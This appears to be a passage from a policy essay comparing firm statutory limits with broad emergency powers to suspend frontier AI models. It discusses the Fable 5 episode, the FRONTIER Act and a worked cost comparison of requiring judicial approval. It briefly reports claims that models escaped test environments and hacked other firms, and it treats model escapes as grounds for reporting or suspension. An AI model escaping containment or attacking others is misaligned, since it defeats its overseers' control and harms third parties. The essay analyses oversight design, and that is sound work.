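### Firm limits or broad powers

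People who want firm limits often begin their argument with Fable 5. In a commentary on an earlier federal draft, LawAI objected that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise and had used powers that were never designed for frontier AI, might not have been lawful, and gave the company no due process. It took no position on whether the danger had justified the government's response. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly criticized the episode as looking like an informal, improvised evaluation of a debatable vulnerability.

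This argument supports a clear procedure but doesn't show how high the threshold for acting should be. LawAI wanted legislation as soon as possible, and a statute could give a company a prompt hearing while letting the government act on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic's draft combines a procedure with a high threshold and an outside decision-maker. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that combination, since it has already had two models suspended. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a legislator might want to hear the case for it from someone who doesn't sell AI models.

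Supporters of broader powers distrust the companies more than the government. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms. She wants "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Schiff told a technology summit in October that competition makes restraint unstable because a company that puts safety first may fall behind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every company.

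These arguments support mandatory oversight more directly than they support broad discretion for officials. The competitive pressure that Schiff describes would weaken if every developer faced the same published limits, even if the government's emergency powers were narrow. But some business leaders agree with the politicians about emergency powers. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

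*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more specific complaint that under the FRONTIER Act the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if no harm followed, but the Secretary could suspend the model only for a catastrophic risk. The criticism is partly right. The Secretary would not have to wait for a disaster, because a small escape could be evidence of a catastrophic risk. But an escape that revealed sloppy containment and no plausible route to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage would not be enough for a suspension, and the government would then have to rely on fines, audits and new minimum requirements.

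The disagreement over requiring a judge's approval depends largely on how often the government's alarms are justified. Suppose stopping a safe model costs $20 million a day, and leaving a dangerous one available does $500 million of harm a day. An official acting alone would stop any suspect model at once, but would take 18 days to correct a mistake. A judge would always rule correctly, but would take three days, during which the model would stay available. Requiring the judge's approval would save $360 million when the alarm was false and cost $1.5 billion when it was real. It would be the better rule if fewer than about 19 per cent of alarms were real.

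The figure depends heavily on how quickly the judge rules and how much harm a dangerous model would do each day. If the judge could rule in half a day, the requirement would be worthwhile as long as no more than 59 per cent of alarms were real. If a dangerous model did $10 billion of harm a day and the judge took three days, that limit would fall to about 1 per cent. Someone who believes that a frontier model could do catastrophic damage within days will therefore want officials to act before a judge rules, even if the officials are usually mistaken, while someone who thinks that most alarms will resemble Anthropic's account of Fable 5 will want the judge to rule first.

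A law could combine parts of both approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately but ending the order after three days unless a judge extended it. With a judge as reliable as the one in the example, a false alarm would cost $60 million and a real danger would do no further harm. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are much longer than this procedure needs. The time it takes to test a model properly might justify part of the difference, since a judge ruling within three days would often have little more than the government's word against the developer's.
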